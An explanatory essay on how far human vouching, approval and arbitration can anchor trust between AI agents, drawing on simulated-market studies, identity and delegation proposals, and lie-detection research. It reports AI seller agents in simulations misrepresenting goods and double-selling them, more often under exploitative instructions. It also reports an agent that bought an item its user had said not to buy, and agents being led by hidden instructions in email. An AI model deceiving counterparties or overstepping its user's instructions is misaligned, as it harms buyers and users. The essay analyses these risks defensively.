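# How reliable is human judgment of trustworthiness as an anchor for multi-agent AI?

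## What it means for a person to anchor trust among AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or payments, rather than only answering questions. People and companies use agents to search, negotiate and buy, and the other party may also be an agent. Agents that deal with each other have to settle how far to trust each other. Several proposals settle this by bringing in a person who answers for an agent, vouches for it, approves its actions, or decides which of two agents to believe. Trust between the agents then depends on that person's judgment, and how reliable that judgment is depends on what exactly the person has to be good at.

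A dental practice might use a purchasing agent to buy twenty refurbished tablets. The agent finds a selling agent that offers them for $4,000, with payment before shipping. The purchasing agent has never dealt with this seller, and the seller has no ratings. The offer comes with a signed statement from a person: "I know the people who run this agent and I have bought from it. You can trust it." That person is a voucher, and the statement is a vouch. The purchasing agent must decide whether to pay.

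This case is invented, but banks already worry about similar ones. In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that agents that make purchases for consumers raise the risk of scams and could expose card details, as Revell (2026) reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*.

### Why one agent cannot take another's word

The selling agent will describe its tablets as available and in good condition. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such descriptions are in a simulated second-hand market. The researchers ran three versions of the market, each with 100 agents, for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each version, put one of five AI models in charge of 20 of the agents, and ran each copy for another week. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe its condition truthfully. Still,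 of the 916 deals the tested sellers committed to, 141 (15.4%) went through although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. When the researchers added instructions to get money out of other agents by such means, the figure was 370 of 1,109 (33.4%).

Under ordinary instructions, few sellers invented goods. More often they promised the same item twice, as in one run where a seller promised its only tablet to two buyers. Each of those conversations could look reasonable on its own. The researchers estimated that a working inspection would have stopped 137 of the 141 bad deals, but shipped goods had no inspection step, and the dental practice's tablets will come by post.

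Larger systems make the problem worse, because agents pass on what they got from other agents. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agent Network*, describe networks in which agents such as a planner, a coder and a reviewer exchange information and hand each other tasks without continuous human supervision. They argue that individually trustworthy agents do not necessarily make a trustworthy network. A small error in one agent's output can spread to the agents after it, and two agents that each behave well can interpret a shared instruction differently. V, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, compare this with computer scientist Ken Thompson's point that anyone who runs a program also relies on the compilers and tools that produced it, usually without seeing them. The selling agent may get its stock figures from an inventory agent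 and its condition grades from another agent. The voucher, who knows the people running the seller, has quite possibly never encountered either.

The purchasing agent also cannot take the vouch itself at face value. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested fake credentials, among other tactics, in a simulated market where consumers' agents deal with restaurants' agents.

### Trust and trustworthiness

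Trustworthiness is how far an agent or person will do what others rely on it to do. Trust is someone's willingness to rely on an agent or person. So trustworthiness is a property of the selling agent, while trust is a state of the voucher or the buyer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* makes the same distinction between a property and an attitude. Writers on computer security often blur it. The definitions of "trust" that NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has collected from its publications include both the confidence one element has in another and a characteristic of an entity.

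In the purchasing case, trust and trustworthiness can easily differ. The voucher may fully trust the selling agent because its replies were quick and courteous, even though the tablets have already gone to someone else. Or the seller may be trustworthy but lose the order because it knows nobody who will vouch for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who really is trustworthy. After a dozen good purchases, a voucher has justified trust in the seller. But if the operator rewrote the agent's instructions last night, that trust may no longer be well-grounded, even though the voucher has done nothing wrong.

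Trust is also specific to what one party trusts another *to do*. Delivering a few boxes of phone chargers on time is weak evidence that a seller will fill a $4,000 order paid up front. The seller also needs competence as well as willingness, since the one that promised the same tablet to two buyers may not have meant to cheat anyone.

Many philosophers think trust requires more than this. They hold that trust, unlike mere reliance, can be betrayed, and some hold that a trustworthy person must act from the right motive, such as goodwill. A buyer of tablets doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it only needs the tablets to be delivered.

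### Where a chain of trust stops

The term "trust anchor" comes from computer security. When a browser opens a shop's website, the site sends a certificate, a small file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certification authority, an organization that issues such files. To check the signature, the browser needs the authority's own key, which may come in another signed certificate. The chain must end at a root certificate that the browser accepts without further proof, and this is the trust anchor. NIST's *trust anchor* entry includes the definition "an authoritative entity for which trust is assumed". Under another definition, the key is trusted because it was built into the hardware or software or delivered by a separate secure route, not because another party vouched for it.

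*PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), the internet standard for this check, takes the anchor as an input and does not test it. The software confirms that the anchor issued the first certificate, that the holder of each certificate issued the next one, and that every certificate was valid at the time. These steps are the same for any anchor, and the choice of anchor is "a matter of policy", so flawless checking along the chain cannot make up for a bad one.

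When a person's opinion serves as the anchor, the biggest change is in what the anchor is supposed to establish. A person who vouches for an agent is saying roughly that it is honest and safe to deal with. A certificate chain confirms that a name goes with a key. Even Extended Validation certificates, for which the authority also checks the identity of the legal entity behind a website, establish only identity. The CA/Browser Forum's *Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026), written by certification authorities and browser makers, expressly exclude any assurance that the certificate's holder is honest or safe to do business with.

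A human anchor is also maintained differently from a root key. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026), Google picks the roots for its Chrome browser using publicly available, verified information, keeps reviewing them, and can remove one whose owner breaks the rules. It also retires roots whose keys are more than 15 years old. Fallible people make these decisions too, and Google has wide discretion over them, but outsiders can look up much of the information behind them. Nobody keeps a similar record on the dental practice's voucher. The voucher's opinion may also shift with how the selling agent presents itself, which the agent can partly control, whereas a root key gives the same result however a request is presented.

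### Identifying, predicting and changing

A human anchor might be reliable at identifying who is behind an agent, at predicting how the agent will behave, or at changing how it behaves.

Suppose the voucher states only that the selling agent belongs to a particular refurbishing firm. That statement identifies the agent, and company documents can confirm it. The practice can then trace the agent's actions to a person who answers for them, whatever that person thinks of the agent.

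But agents are harder to identify than websites. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have an accurate record, but nothing links the charge to the task. The retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which agent placed the order. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent.

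Even perfect attribution would not answer the purchasing agent's question. Yao and colleagues give the example of an urgent message to wire $480,000 to a vendor's "updated" account, with the note "CFO pre-approved". Existing protocols can establish who sent a message and that it is well formed, but nobody should carry out some of the instructions that pass those checks.

Telling someone they can trust an agent is a prediction, and figures from Wang and colleagues suggest how wrong it can be. Under ordinary instructions, sellers running on GPT-5.4 completed bad deals in 13.9% of their commitments, and sellers running on GPT-5.5 did so in 13.1%. Someone who watched both for that week would have had little reason to prefer either. Under the adversarial instructions, the rate rose to 55.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.2% for GPT-5.5. This was a simulation, and the added instructions explicitly told the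 agents to exploit others, so the size of the jump can't be used to estimate what would happen in ordinary commerce. But it does show that predicting an agent's behavior involves predicting what its operator will tell it to do, which the person vouching for it may not know.

A person who cannot predict a seller's behavior may still be useful by changing it. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, and only sellers knew the quality of their goods. When ratings were the only restraint, sellers misstated quality. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a warrant, a deposit they forfeited if a buyer challenged the claim and it turned out to be false. A seller's profit on an item was then the price for the advertised quality, minus the cost of the quality supplied, minus the deposit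 if a challenge succeeded. If buyers always challenge false claims, lying is unprofitable once the deposit exceeds the gain from the lie. Warrants reduced deception, and the mechanism does not require anyone to be a good judge of character. However, sellers put up their own deposits and no human vouched for anyone, so the simulation does not directly show that a person's stake would have the same effect.

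People can also make agents behave worse without intending to. When Wang and colleagues gave their agents sales and purchase targets with deadlines, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although the agents were not told to break any rules.

The reliability of human judgment as an anchor therefore depends on whether people can establish who is behind an agent, whether they can predict how it will behave, and whether their involvement makes it behave better. A person who vouches for an agent might do well on one of these and fail on the others. Research on how well people detect lies bears mainly on prediction, and calling an agent "trustworthy" is also a prediction about how it will behave.

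### Scoring a voucher

An advantage of predictions is that we can count how often they come true. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the voucher has judged 200 selling agents and somebody later found out how each one behaved.

| | Voucher warns against the agent | Voucher vouches for the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy agents | 24 (hits) | 16 (misses) | 40 |
| Trustworthy agents | 40 (false alarms) | 120 (correct vouches) | 160 |
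| Total | 64 | 136 | 200 |

A hit is an untrustworthy agent that the voucher warns against. The voucher warns against 24 of the 40 untrustworthy agents, a hit rate of 60%. A false alarm is a trustworthy agent that the voucher warns against, which happens with 40 of the 160 trustworthy agents, a rate of 25%. In lie detection, a hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a false alarm is a truth that the judge calls a lie. The gap between the two rates matters more than either rate alone, because a voucher who warned against everybody would have a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

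The base rate is the share of untrustworthy agents, or of liars, among all those that someone judges. In the table it is 40 of 200, or 20%. It can make accuracy, the share of all judgments that are correct, a misleading measure of skill. The voucher was right about 24 untrustworthy agents and 120 trustworthy ones, a total of 144 of 200, or 72%, but a person who vouched for every agent without looking would have scored 80%. For this reason experimenters often use equal numbers of honest and dishonest cases, so that blind guessing of any sort averages 50% and a higher score reflects some skill. With 100 agents of each kind and the same hit and false-alarm rates, this voucher would get 135 right, or 67.5%.

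Calibration is the match between how much someone is trusted and how reliable they are. Of the 136 agents that received a vouch, 120 (88%) were trustworthy, so a purchasing agent is well calibrated if it gives a vouched-for seller an 88% chance of being trustworthy. It will lose money if it treats the vouch as near certainty and turn away good sellers if it puts the chance at 50%. V and colleagues, drawing on Lee and See's earlier work on automation, count both over-trust and under-trust as problems. How far a vouch should move the buyer's belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often trustworthy agents get a vouch than untrustworthy agents do (here 75% against 40%).

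Calibration can also fail even if the voucher's skill stays the same. Suppose the base rate doubles to 40%, so that 80 of the 200 agents are untrustworthy, while the hit and false-alarm rates don't change. The voucher now vouches for 122 agents, of which 90 are trustworthy, so the share of vouched-for agents who are trustworthy drops from 88% to 74%. In the simulated market, a change of instructions more than doubled the share of bad deals, so a buyer that learned last month how reliable a vouch was may be wrong about it today.

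## Four jobs that proposals give to people

People could have a role at four points in the tablet purchase. The selling agent's owner may have to answer for what it does. A past customer vouches for the agent. The manager of the dental practice can approve or refuse the $4,000 payment. If the tablets arrive with cracked screens but the selling agent reports that they left in good condition, somebody has to decide which agent to believe. These jobs call for different judgments, and a person can answer for an agent without judging it.

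### Answering for an agent

The simplest proposals require only that others can find out who an agent belongs to. *The Human Root of Trust* (2026), a public-domain framework, rests on the rule "Every agent must trace to a human." It describes several ways this fails today. Some agents have no accountable person behind them. Others have only a username or an API key (a secret code that programs use to log in), which people can share or steal. Sometimes everyone knows the person, but nobody has a record of what the agent did.

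Their answer has three layers. A biometric check, such as a face or iris scan, establishes that a real and unique person is giving the authorization. A chip in that person's phone or computer then signs the authorization with a cryptographic key that never leaves the chip. Finally, before the agent carries out each action, software compares the action with what the person authorized, and afterwards it signs a receipt of what happened and when. The seller's owner might authorize the agent to sell refurbished stock for up to $5,000 an order, and the dental practice would get a receipt that can be traced to the owner.

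The chain gets longer when agents delegate to other agents. *Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026) addresses this case. It is one person's draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and was due to expire on October 3, 2026. In Beyer's model, each grant of authority has a scope, a duration and conditions. An agent can pass on part of its authority but never more than it has, and if the owner withdraws a grant, every later grant that depends on it lapses too. When two agents meet, each presents its identity and its chain of grants so the other can check whether it is acting within its authority. Beyer leaves open how the agents should decide whether to trust each other.

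*Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building on the technology that lets people sign in to one website with an account from another. The agent's owner logs in with an identity provider, the service that confirms who a user is, and registers the agent there. The owner then issues a delegation token, a signed file that sets out what the agent may do. A website or another agent can check the token with the provider to learn that it is dealing with an AI agent, whom that agent acts for, and what permissions it has.

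A commercial version already exists. World, an identity company that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives them a digital ID. World ID for Agents, which uses a toolkit called AgentKit, lets a verified person register one or many agents. Those agents can then prove to a website that a unique person is behind them without revealing who it is (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). In October 2026, World included agent verification in a set of tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

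When AgentLair (2026), a company that provides email for agents, runs such a check, it looks up the agent's digital wallet in a registry and finds an anonymous ID, which confirms that some verified person authorized the agent. Agents that pass get three free emails before they have to pay. This can stop one person from using a thousand agents to collect free emails, but a buyer who has lost $4,000 still wouldn't know whom to sue, because the ID is anonymous.

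So an anonymous proof of humanity does not by itself identify anyone who can be held accountable. *The Human Root of Trust* has the same problem, because it lets the owner remain anonymous yet promises receipts that will stand up in legal proceedings. Someone would need the power to reveal the owner's identity, and the framework does not settle who.

### The case for requiring a person

When an agent causes a loss, someone has to pay for it. South and colleagues discuss a 2024 case in British Columbia in which Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal disagreed because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. The customer could hold the airline liable whether or not anyone there was a good judge of chatbots.

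Under the legal doctrine of apparent authority, a business can be bound by a deal that its representative seemed entitled to make, even if the business never gave permission. This protects the other party but can lead to disputes over whether the representative really seemed authorized. With a signed delegation, the buyer can check the seller's authority before paying. *The Human Root of Trust* requires the chain of delegation to end in a single human being, not a company. This seems too strict, because a dental practice that wants its $4,000 back may be better off pursuing a company with a bank account.

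Another argument is that software can produce usernames, keys and glowing references in bulk, but it can't produce more people. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.6 million registered agents within days of its launch, and Snow writes that nobody could reliably tell how many people were behind them. On a network like that, one person could have a thousand agents praise each other's reliability, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. According to EconoTimes in *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World argued in October 2026 that because the number of agents can keep growing while the human population stays finite, limits on requests or purchases make more sense if a website can tie agents to people.

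World has a commercial interest in that conclusion. According to Axios in *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), the company has struggled to get ordinary internet users to sign up and now pitches its checks to businesses. Snow counts at least ten countries that have banned or investigated it over privacy and data concerns. AgentLair is also describing a feature of its own product. By contrast, *The Human Root of Trust* offers no product and asks for no credit, Beyer is listed as independent, and South and colleagues work mostly at universities.

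The argument from numbers is good regardless of who makes it. It would be weaker if people rented out their verified identities, and some might, since World attracted many of its early users by offering them cryptocurrency for a scan. It is an argument for counting people, which does not require any of them to have chosen a good agent.

### An owner who is honest but mistaken

Suppose the owner of the refurbishing firm is honest and has done everything these proposals require. The owner has passed an iris scan, registered the selling agent, and signed a permission letting it sell up to $5,000 of tablets per order. The owner believes the agent checks the stockroom before every sale. It did until last week, when an update made it rely on the previous night's stock list. This morning it sold the firm's last twenty tablets to a school, and now it sells the same twenty to the dental practice.

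Every check succeeds. A real person owns the agent, the sale is within the agent's permissions, and the receipt accurately records what the agent promised. The dental practice still pays $4,000 for tablets that are on their way to a school. The practice can then use the receipt to find the owner, who is honest and will probably refund the money. But the practice could not have used it to spot the problem before paying, because none of the checks tested whether the owner was right about the agent.

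Proponents sometimes blur this distinction. *The Human Root of Trust* describes an agent inside a verified chain of authorization as "more trustworthy" than one outside it. South and colleagues write that when agents authenticate each other, they can trust each other's "intentions, capabilities, and authority". Authentication can establish an agent's authority, but not its capabilities, which the selling agent's owner misjudged.

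South and colleagues suggest a partial remedy in which the credential describes an agent's capabilities and failure modes. They imagine a physician's agent that can read text but not watch video. If its credential listed this limitation, a medical portal could ask a human to look at the video in a patient's file. But someone has to know about a limitation to list it. If the refurbishing firm's owner had written such a description last month, it would still include a stock check that no longer works.

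In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) distinguish more carefully between identity and trustworthiness. They point out a similar gap in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard from Google, PayPal and others. Under AP2, a signed "mandate" proves what a user authorized an agent to buy, but not that the agent reasoned correctly before making the purchase.

A traceability requirement may still improve a buyer's odds by keeping some people away. In the earlier invented market, 40 of the 200 agents are untrustworthy. Suppose that 15 of those belong to swindlers who refuse to be traced, and the other 25 are faulty agents that belong to honest people. If the practice deals only with traceable agents, the trustworthy share rises from 160 of 200 (80%) to 160 of 185 (86%), but all 25 faulty agents are still on the market.

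### Vouching for someone

Software projects are already trying out vouchers. Open-source projects make their code public and let outsiders propose changes, usually through a "pull request" that maintainers review. Preparing a change used to take enough effort to deter most careless contributors, but AI tools now let people produce plausible-looking changes that they barely understand. In response, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in February 2026.

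According to the tool's documentation, *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), a newcomer posts a message to the project. If a maintainer replies "vouch", the software adds the newcomer's username to a text file. When somebody submits a pull request, the software checks the file for their name and can close the request automatically if the name isn't there. Maintainers can also block a user with "denounce" and can give a reason. Each project decides whom to vouch for and on what grounds.

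Those grounds can be slight. On Hashimoto's own projects, people can get a vouch by introducing themselves and describing how they would like to contribute, according to his FAQ, which It's FOSS quotes in *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*. Reviewers still decide whether to accept each change, so a vouch means roughly that the maintainer thinks the person seems sincere and is worth a reviewer's time. That may be enough to deter people who submit junk to dozens of projects, but an AI system can write a good introduction too. Vouch lets bots through automatically, so maintainers are judging people, but a vouched-for person can still submit an agent's work.

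Hashimoto labels the tool experimental, and early reports of its use describe the rules more than the results. Ghostty, his terminal program, requires a maintainer to vouch for first-time contributors. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) reports that contributors who have been vouched for can submit further changes without asking again. Other projects have stopped choosing among outsiders. The web browser project Ladybird no longer takes public pull requests, and its maintainers write the code themselves with a lot of help from coding agents. Outsiders can still report bugs and test the software.

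In *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, Chiang (2026) argues that restricting newcomers reduces the volume of bad submissions but doesn't solve the problem of trust. Chiang cites two attacks on open-source software, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, in which the malicious releases came from developer accounts that were already trusted. Neither case tests Vouch, but a list of approved names would not have kept those accounts out.

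When projects share their lists of trusted people, each decision to trust someone rests on less human judgment. Vouch lets a project read other projects' lists, so trust earned in one place can carry over to another. A maintainer might vouch for a student who wants to correct the spelling in a manual, and a project that handles passwords might then admit the student because of that list. If two more projects copy the name, four projects trust the student on the basis of one maintainer's judgment about spelling corrections. A programmer posting as rosslazer, in *Show HN: A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, has already combined public lists into a score that gives more weight to vouches from popular projects. The plan is to use the score to approve contributors automatically. Tangled, another platform for hosting code, has a vouching system similar to Hashimoto's.

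*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a "web of trust" in which agents issue the credentials. The authors work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company also develops protocols for agents. An agent's reputation would be a collection of signed statements about particular skills. An agent that needs a legal document translated could look for one with a credential in legal translation from a reputable AI consortium. This improves on a shared list of names, because a credential for correcting spelling would not count as one for handling passwords.

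Credentials still require a judgment about who is fit to issue them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be good at its own work without knowing enough to judge whether others are capable or trustworthy, and suggest that it consult an outside verifier before passing on permissions. Somebody has to choose that verifier, and at some point it will probably be a person.

People could also stake money when they vouch. Intuition, which builds a system for recording people's statements about agents and other things, argues that statements should count for more when people stake more on them. Suppose one person stakes $10,000 that the tablet seller is reliable, and twenty former customers stake $50 each that it isn't. Weighted by stake, the verdict is ten to one in the seller's favor, although only one of the 21 people supports it. The amount people stake depends on how much they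 can afford to lose as well as how sure they are, and Hu and Rong list an advantage for the wealthy among the weaknesses of stakes in general. The better argument for stakes is probably that they give people a reason to check before vouching.

### Approving an action

An approver only has to decide whether an agent should do one particular thing, not whether it is trustworthy in general. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents carry out routine, reversible tasks under standing permissions. In high-stakes settings such as healthcare, an agent would get permission only when it needs it and only for the task at hand, with a human's approval where appropriate. These limits guard against the confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program that has valid credentials into misusing them. The selling agent could pass every identity check and still follow a malicious instruction hidden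 in an email.

If the dental practice's purchasing agent asks for approval, the manager sees a request to pay this seller $4,000 for twenty tablets. The manager knows whether the practice needs the tablets and can afford them, probably better than any agent does. But the manager's information about whether the tablets exist comes from the purchasing agent, which got it from the selling agent. So the manager is the right person to judge what the practice wants, but approval also involves a prediction about the seller, and the manager has no better evidence for that than the purchasing agent has.

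People can also approve rules in advance. In an example from South and colleagues, a user writes that an agent may use the folders for a certain project but not the financial ones. A language model turns this into a precise list of permissions, which the user corrects if necessary and approves. The user has to notice what is missing from the list. If the model blocks a folder named "financials2023" but allows one named "planning" that contains everyone's salaries, the user will catch the mistake only by remembering what is in "planning". South and colleagues acknowledge that the translation may be unreliable and leave testing it to future work.

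Even a well-informed approver has limited time. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or making too many errors, and they expect the answer to depend on the task. At one minute per request, 300 requests a day would take five hours. An approver who clicks "approve" without reading is still accountable for the result but no longer contributes any judgment.

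### Deciding between agents

An arbiter usually comes in after something has gone wrong. In the systems Hu and Rong describe, software can sometimes establish whether an agent has broken the rules and should lose its deposit. When it can't, the decision may go to human arbitrators or a group of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a certified human expert or a panel of adjudicators could check the result of a task when whoever commissioned the task can't.

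How hard the arbiter's job is depends on what evidence they can see. In the cracked tablets example, an arbiter who has the courier's photographs from the pickup can compare them with the tablets on the desk. An arbiter who has only the two agents' messages must decide which account sounds true, which amounts to detecting a lie. Hu and Rong recommend basing penalties on objective faults that others can reproduce, which would spare arbiters much of this lie detection. They also warn that parties may collude in the ruling.

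Long chains of agents make good evidence harder to get. Tomašev and colleagues expect that an agent will often be unable to watch everyone who works on its task. If it hires a second agent, which hires a third, the second would monitor the third and send back a signed report. In a later dispute, that report might be the arbiter's only evidence of the third agent's work. The signature proves who wrote the report, but the arbiter still has to decide whether to believe it.

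Arbiters may also have to work out who is to blame. Tomašev and colleagues want audits to distinguish an agent that failed at its task from one that faithfully carried out a malicious instruction. In the case of the twice-sold tablets, the arbiter would need to know whether the owner had noticed the faulty stock list and kept selling anyway. If the firm's records don't settle this, the arbiter again has to judge whether a person is telling the truth.

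### Six grounds of trust between agents

Hu and Rong instead ask what agents could rely on when no person is supervising them. They compare six grounds for trust. Human judgment plays a part in all six, though often long before two agents interact.

| Ground | What an agent relies on | Where human judgment enters |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | A signed credential, for example from an auditor | The issuer, if human, judges whether the other agent deserves it |
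| Claim | The other agent's description of itself | Its developer or owner may write the description, and may be wrong |
| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of what the other agent did or what software it ran | People decide what an agent has to prove |
| Stake | A deposit that the other agent can lose | People set the amount and the rules, and may settle disputes |
| Reputation | Ratings and reviews from earlier dealings | Human raters judge how those dealings went |
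| Constraint | Technical limits on what the other agent can do | People decide which actions are too dangerous to allow |

A signed statement vouching for one agent is a brief, and it becomes part of a reputation when someone combines it with other vouches to compute a score. Hu and Rong would not let either one decide whether an important transaction goes ahead, because an agent can keep its credentials after it stops behaving well, or build a good reputation on small deals in order to cheat on a large one. They recommend using reputation to rank possible partners and decide how closely to check them, and relying on proofs and deposits for actions that could do serious harm. In all cases, agents should have only the permissions they need.

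These proposals keep a role for people when the stakes are high. For consequential actions such as large payments, people would review exceptions. Where lives are at stake, people would directly supervise or approve the actions, in addition to all the other safeguards.

This would reduce how often people have to judge an agent, but they would still have to write good rules. Hu and Rong point out that an agent can correctly prove that it carried out a harmful policy. A rule has practical advantages over a vouch, because several people can examine it before anyone relies on it, test it on past cases, and correct it when it fails. The dental practice could adopt a rule that its agent releases the $4,000 only after a courier has inspected and collected twenty working tablets. The selling agent may have won over the person who vouched for it by being courteous and convincing, but that wouldn't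 satisfy the rule.

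## How well people tell lies from truth

An arbiter who has only two agents' conflicting messages must judge whether somebody is telling the truth, and so must a voucher who has only talked with a seller's owner. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment since at least the 1940s, and most of their experiments use the same design.

### The standard experiment

In lie-detection experiments, volunteers called senders make true and false statements about their opinions or about something they saw or did. The researchers know which statements are false because they tell the senders when to lie. Other volunteers, called judges, watch, hear or read the statements and say which ones are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would average 50% correct.

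*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines these experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. It covers 206 documents, 73 of them unpublished, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each assessed 16 strangers, and a typical statement lasted 52 seconds. The meta-analysis excludes studies in which the judges knew the senders, had special training or used aids such as a polygraph.

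On average, judges classified about 54% of the statements correctly. They recognized 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, which gives a hit rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 39%, a gap of 8 points. The invented voucher who judged 200 selling agents had a gap of 35 points, so that example assumed much better judgment than these judges showed.

Few studies had results far from the average, and those that did were small. The best group of judges averaged 73% correct and the worst 31%, but fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%. In the largest study, with 10,304 judgments, 54.3% were correct. Judges did about as well with a written transcript as with a sound recording or a video with sound, but worse with silent video.

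### Why 54% is not the same as chance

People have some ability to detect lies. When Bond and DePaulo gave more weight to the more precise studies, they found an average accuracy of 53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 53.3% to 53.6%. This small difference from 50% is unlikely to be luck, because they had far more than 10,000 judgments. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically differs from 50 by about 5, so 54 heads would be unremarkable. In 10,000 tosses, the number typically differs from 5,000 by only about 50, so 5,400 heads would be overwhelming evidence of a biased coin.

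Researchers often describe the size of such an ability with d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection*…, gives a d of 0.41 for Bond and DePaulo's lie-or-truth judgments. Judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, and a d of about 0.4 for that 8-point gap implies a spread among judges of around 20 points. Most of that spread is probably luck, since a judge who hears only eight truths can easily get one or two more or fewer right than usual. If each judge assessed hundreds of statements, the luck would even out and d would rise without anyone getting better at catching liars.

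Bond and DePaulo point out that an effect of this size is larger than about 60% of those social psychologists study. That is a good reason to think the ability is real, but it doesn't make the ability useful. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgments, also concludes that people's lie detection can be poor in absolute terms and still substantially better than chance statistically.

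Another measure, d′ ("d-prime"), captures how much more honest truths appear to judges than lies do, and Bond and DePaulo's average for it was 0.24. On the usual statistical assumptions, this means that a randomly chosen truth would seem more honest than a randomly chosen lie about 57% of the time. An edge this small can add up over thousands of decisions, but it is little help to the dental practice, which is paying this seller only once.

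### Truth bias and the veracity effect

Judges called about 56% of the statements true, although usually only half were. This tendency to judge statements true too often is called truth bias. It leads to the veracity effect, in which people judge truths correctly more often than lies. Someone inclined to believe statements will get many of the true ones right without having noticed anything about them.

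More recent experiments show the same pattern. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews*, 79% of observers who saw a truthful interviewee judged correctly, compared with 47% of those who saw a liar. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, which tested 394 people, the figures were 69% and 36%, and overall accuracy was 52%.

Truth bias is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody asks people to judge each statement. It also seems stronger in conversation. In Bond and DePaulo's data, judges who were talking with the sender called 65% of statements true, compared with 56% for judges who observed the sender talking with somebody else. The judges in the conversation were no better at telling lies from truths. After a long, friendly call with the seller's owner, a voucher may therefore be more trusting but no better informed about the owner's honesty.

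Levine explains truth bias with truth-default theory, which holds that people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Believing others usually works well because most communication is honest. The deception researcher Street disputes that there is a default and argues that, when the available cues are of little use, people make an informed guess based on the situation.

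Vouchers would probably not become more accurate just by being more suspicious. In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how readily judges call a statement a lie, rather than in how well they can tell lies from truths. Similarly, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports that trusting people believe more statements but are no more or less accurate overall.

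### How accuracy depends on the number of lies

Because people do better on truths than on lies, their overall accuracy depends on how many lies they hear. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, gives a formula that he developed with Hee Sun Park:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

The table applies it to 1,000 statements, using Bond and DePaulo's rates of 61% and 47%.

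| Share of lies | Truths believed | Lies caught | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of someone who believes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 305 of 500 | 235 of 500 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 10% | 549 of 900 | 47 of 100 | 59.6% | 90% |
| 1% | about 604 of 990 | about 5 of 10 | 60.9% | 99% |

The judge's accuracy rises from 54% to 61% down the table, but the judge still misses more than half of the lies. The person who believes everything catches no lies but scores 99% when lies are rare.

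A voucher can be right most of the time without being able to tell lies from truth. Suppose a voucher believes 95% of what sellers claim, whether or not it is true. The voucher will be right 94% of the time if 1% of the claims are lies, but only 50% of the time if half are. To find out whether a voucher can catch liars, a buyer needs to see how the voucher judged past liars, and an honest market has few of them.

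Researchers have mostly avoided this problem by making half of the statements lies, as they did for 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analyzed. The 54% figure therefore describes accuracy when half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias, the veracity effect and the implications of almost always using equal numbers of truths and lies. The separate figures for truths and lies are a better guide than the 54% to settings where lies are rarer.

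Even those figures may shift, because the formula assumes that people judge the same way however common lies are. *Rejoinder to Levine, Clare et al.'s Comparison* (2015) disputes this, arguing that judgments change with the deceptiveness of the messages. Bond and DePaulo note that liars who can choose their targets should choose the most trusting people, so a voucher known to be easy to win over may attract more dishonest sellers than the market average.

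### Professionals, confidence and training

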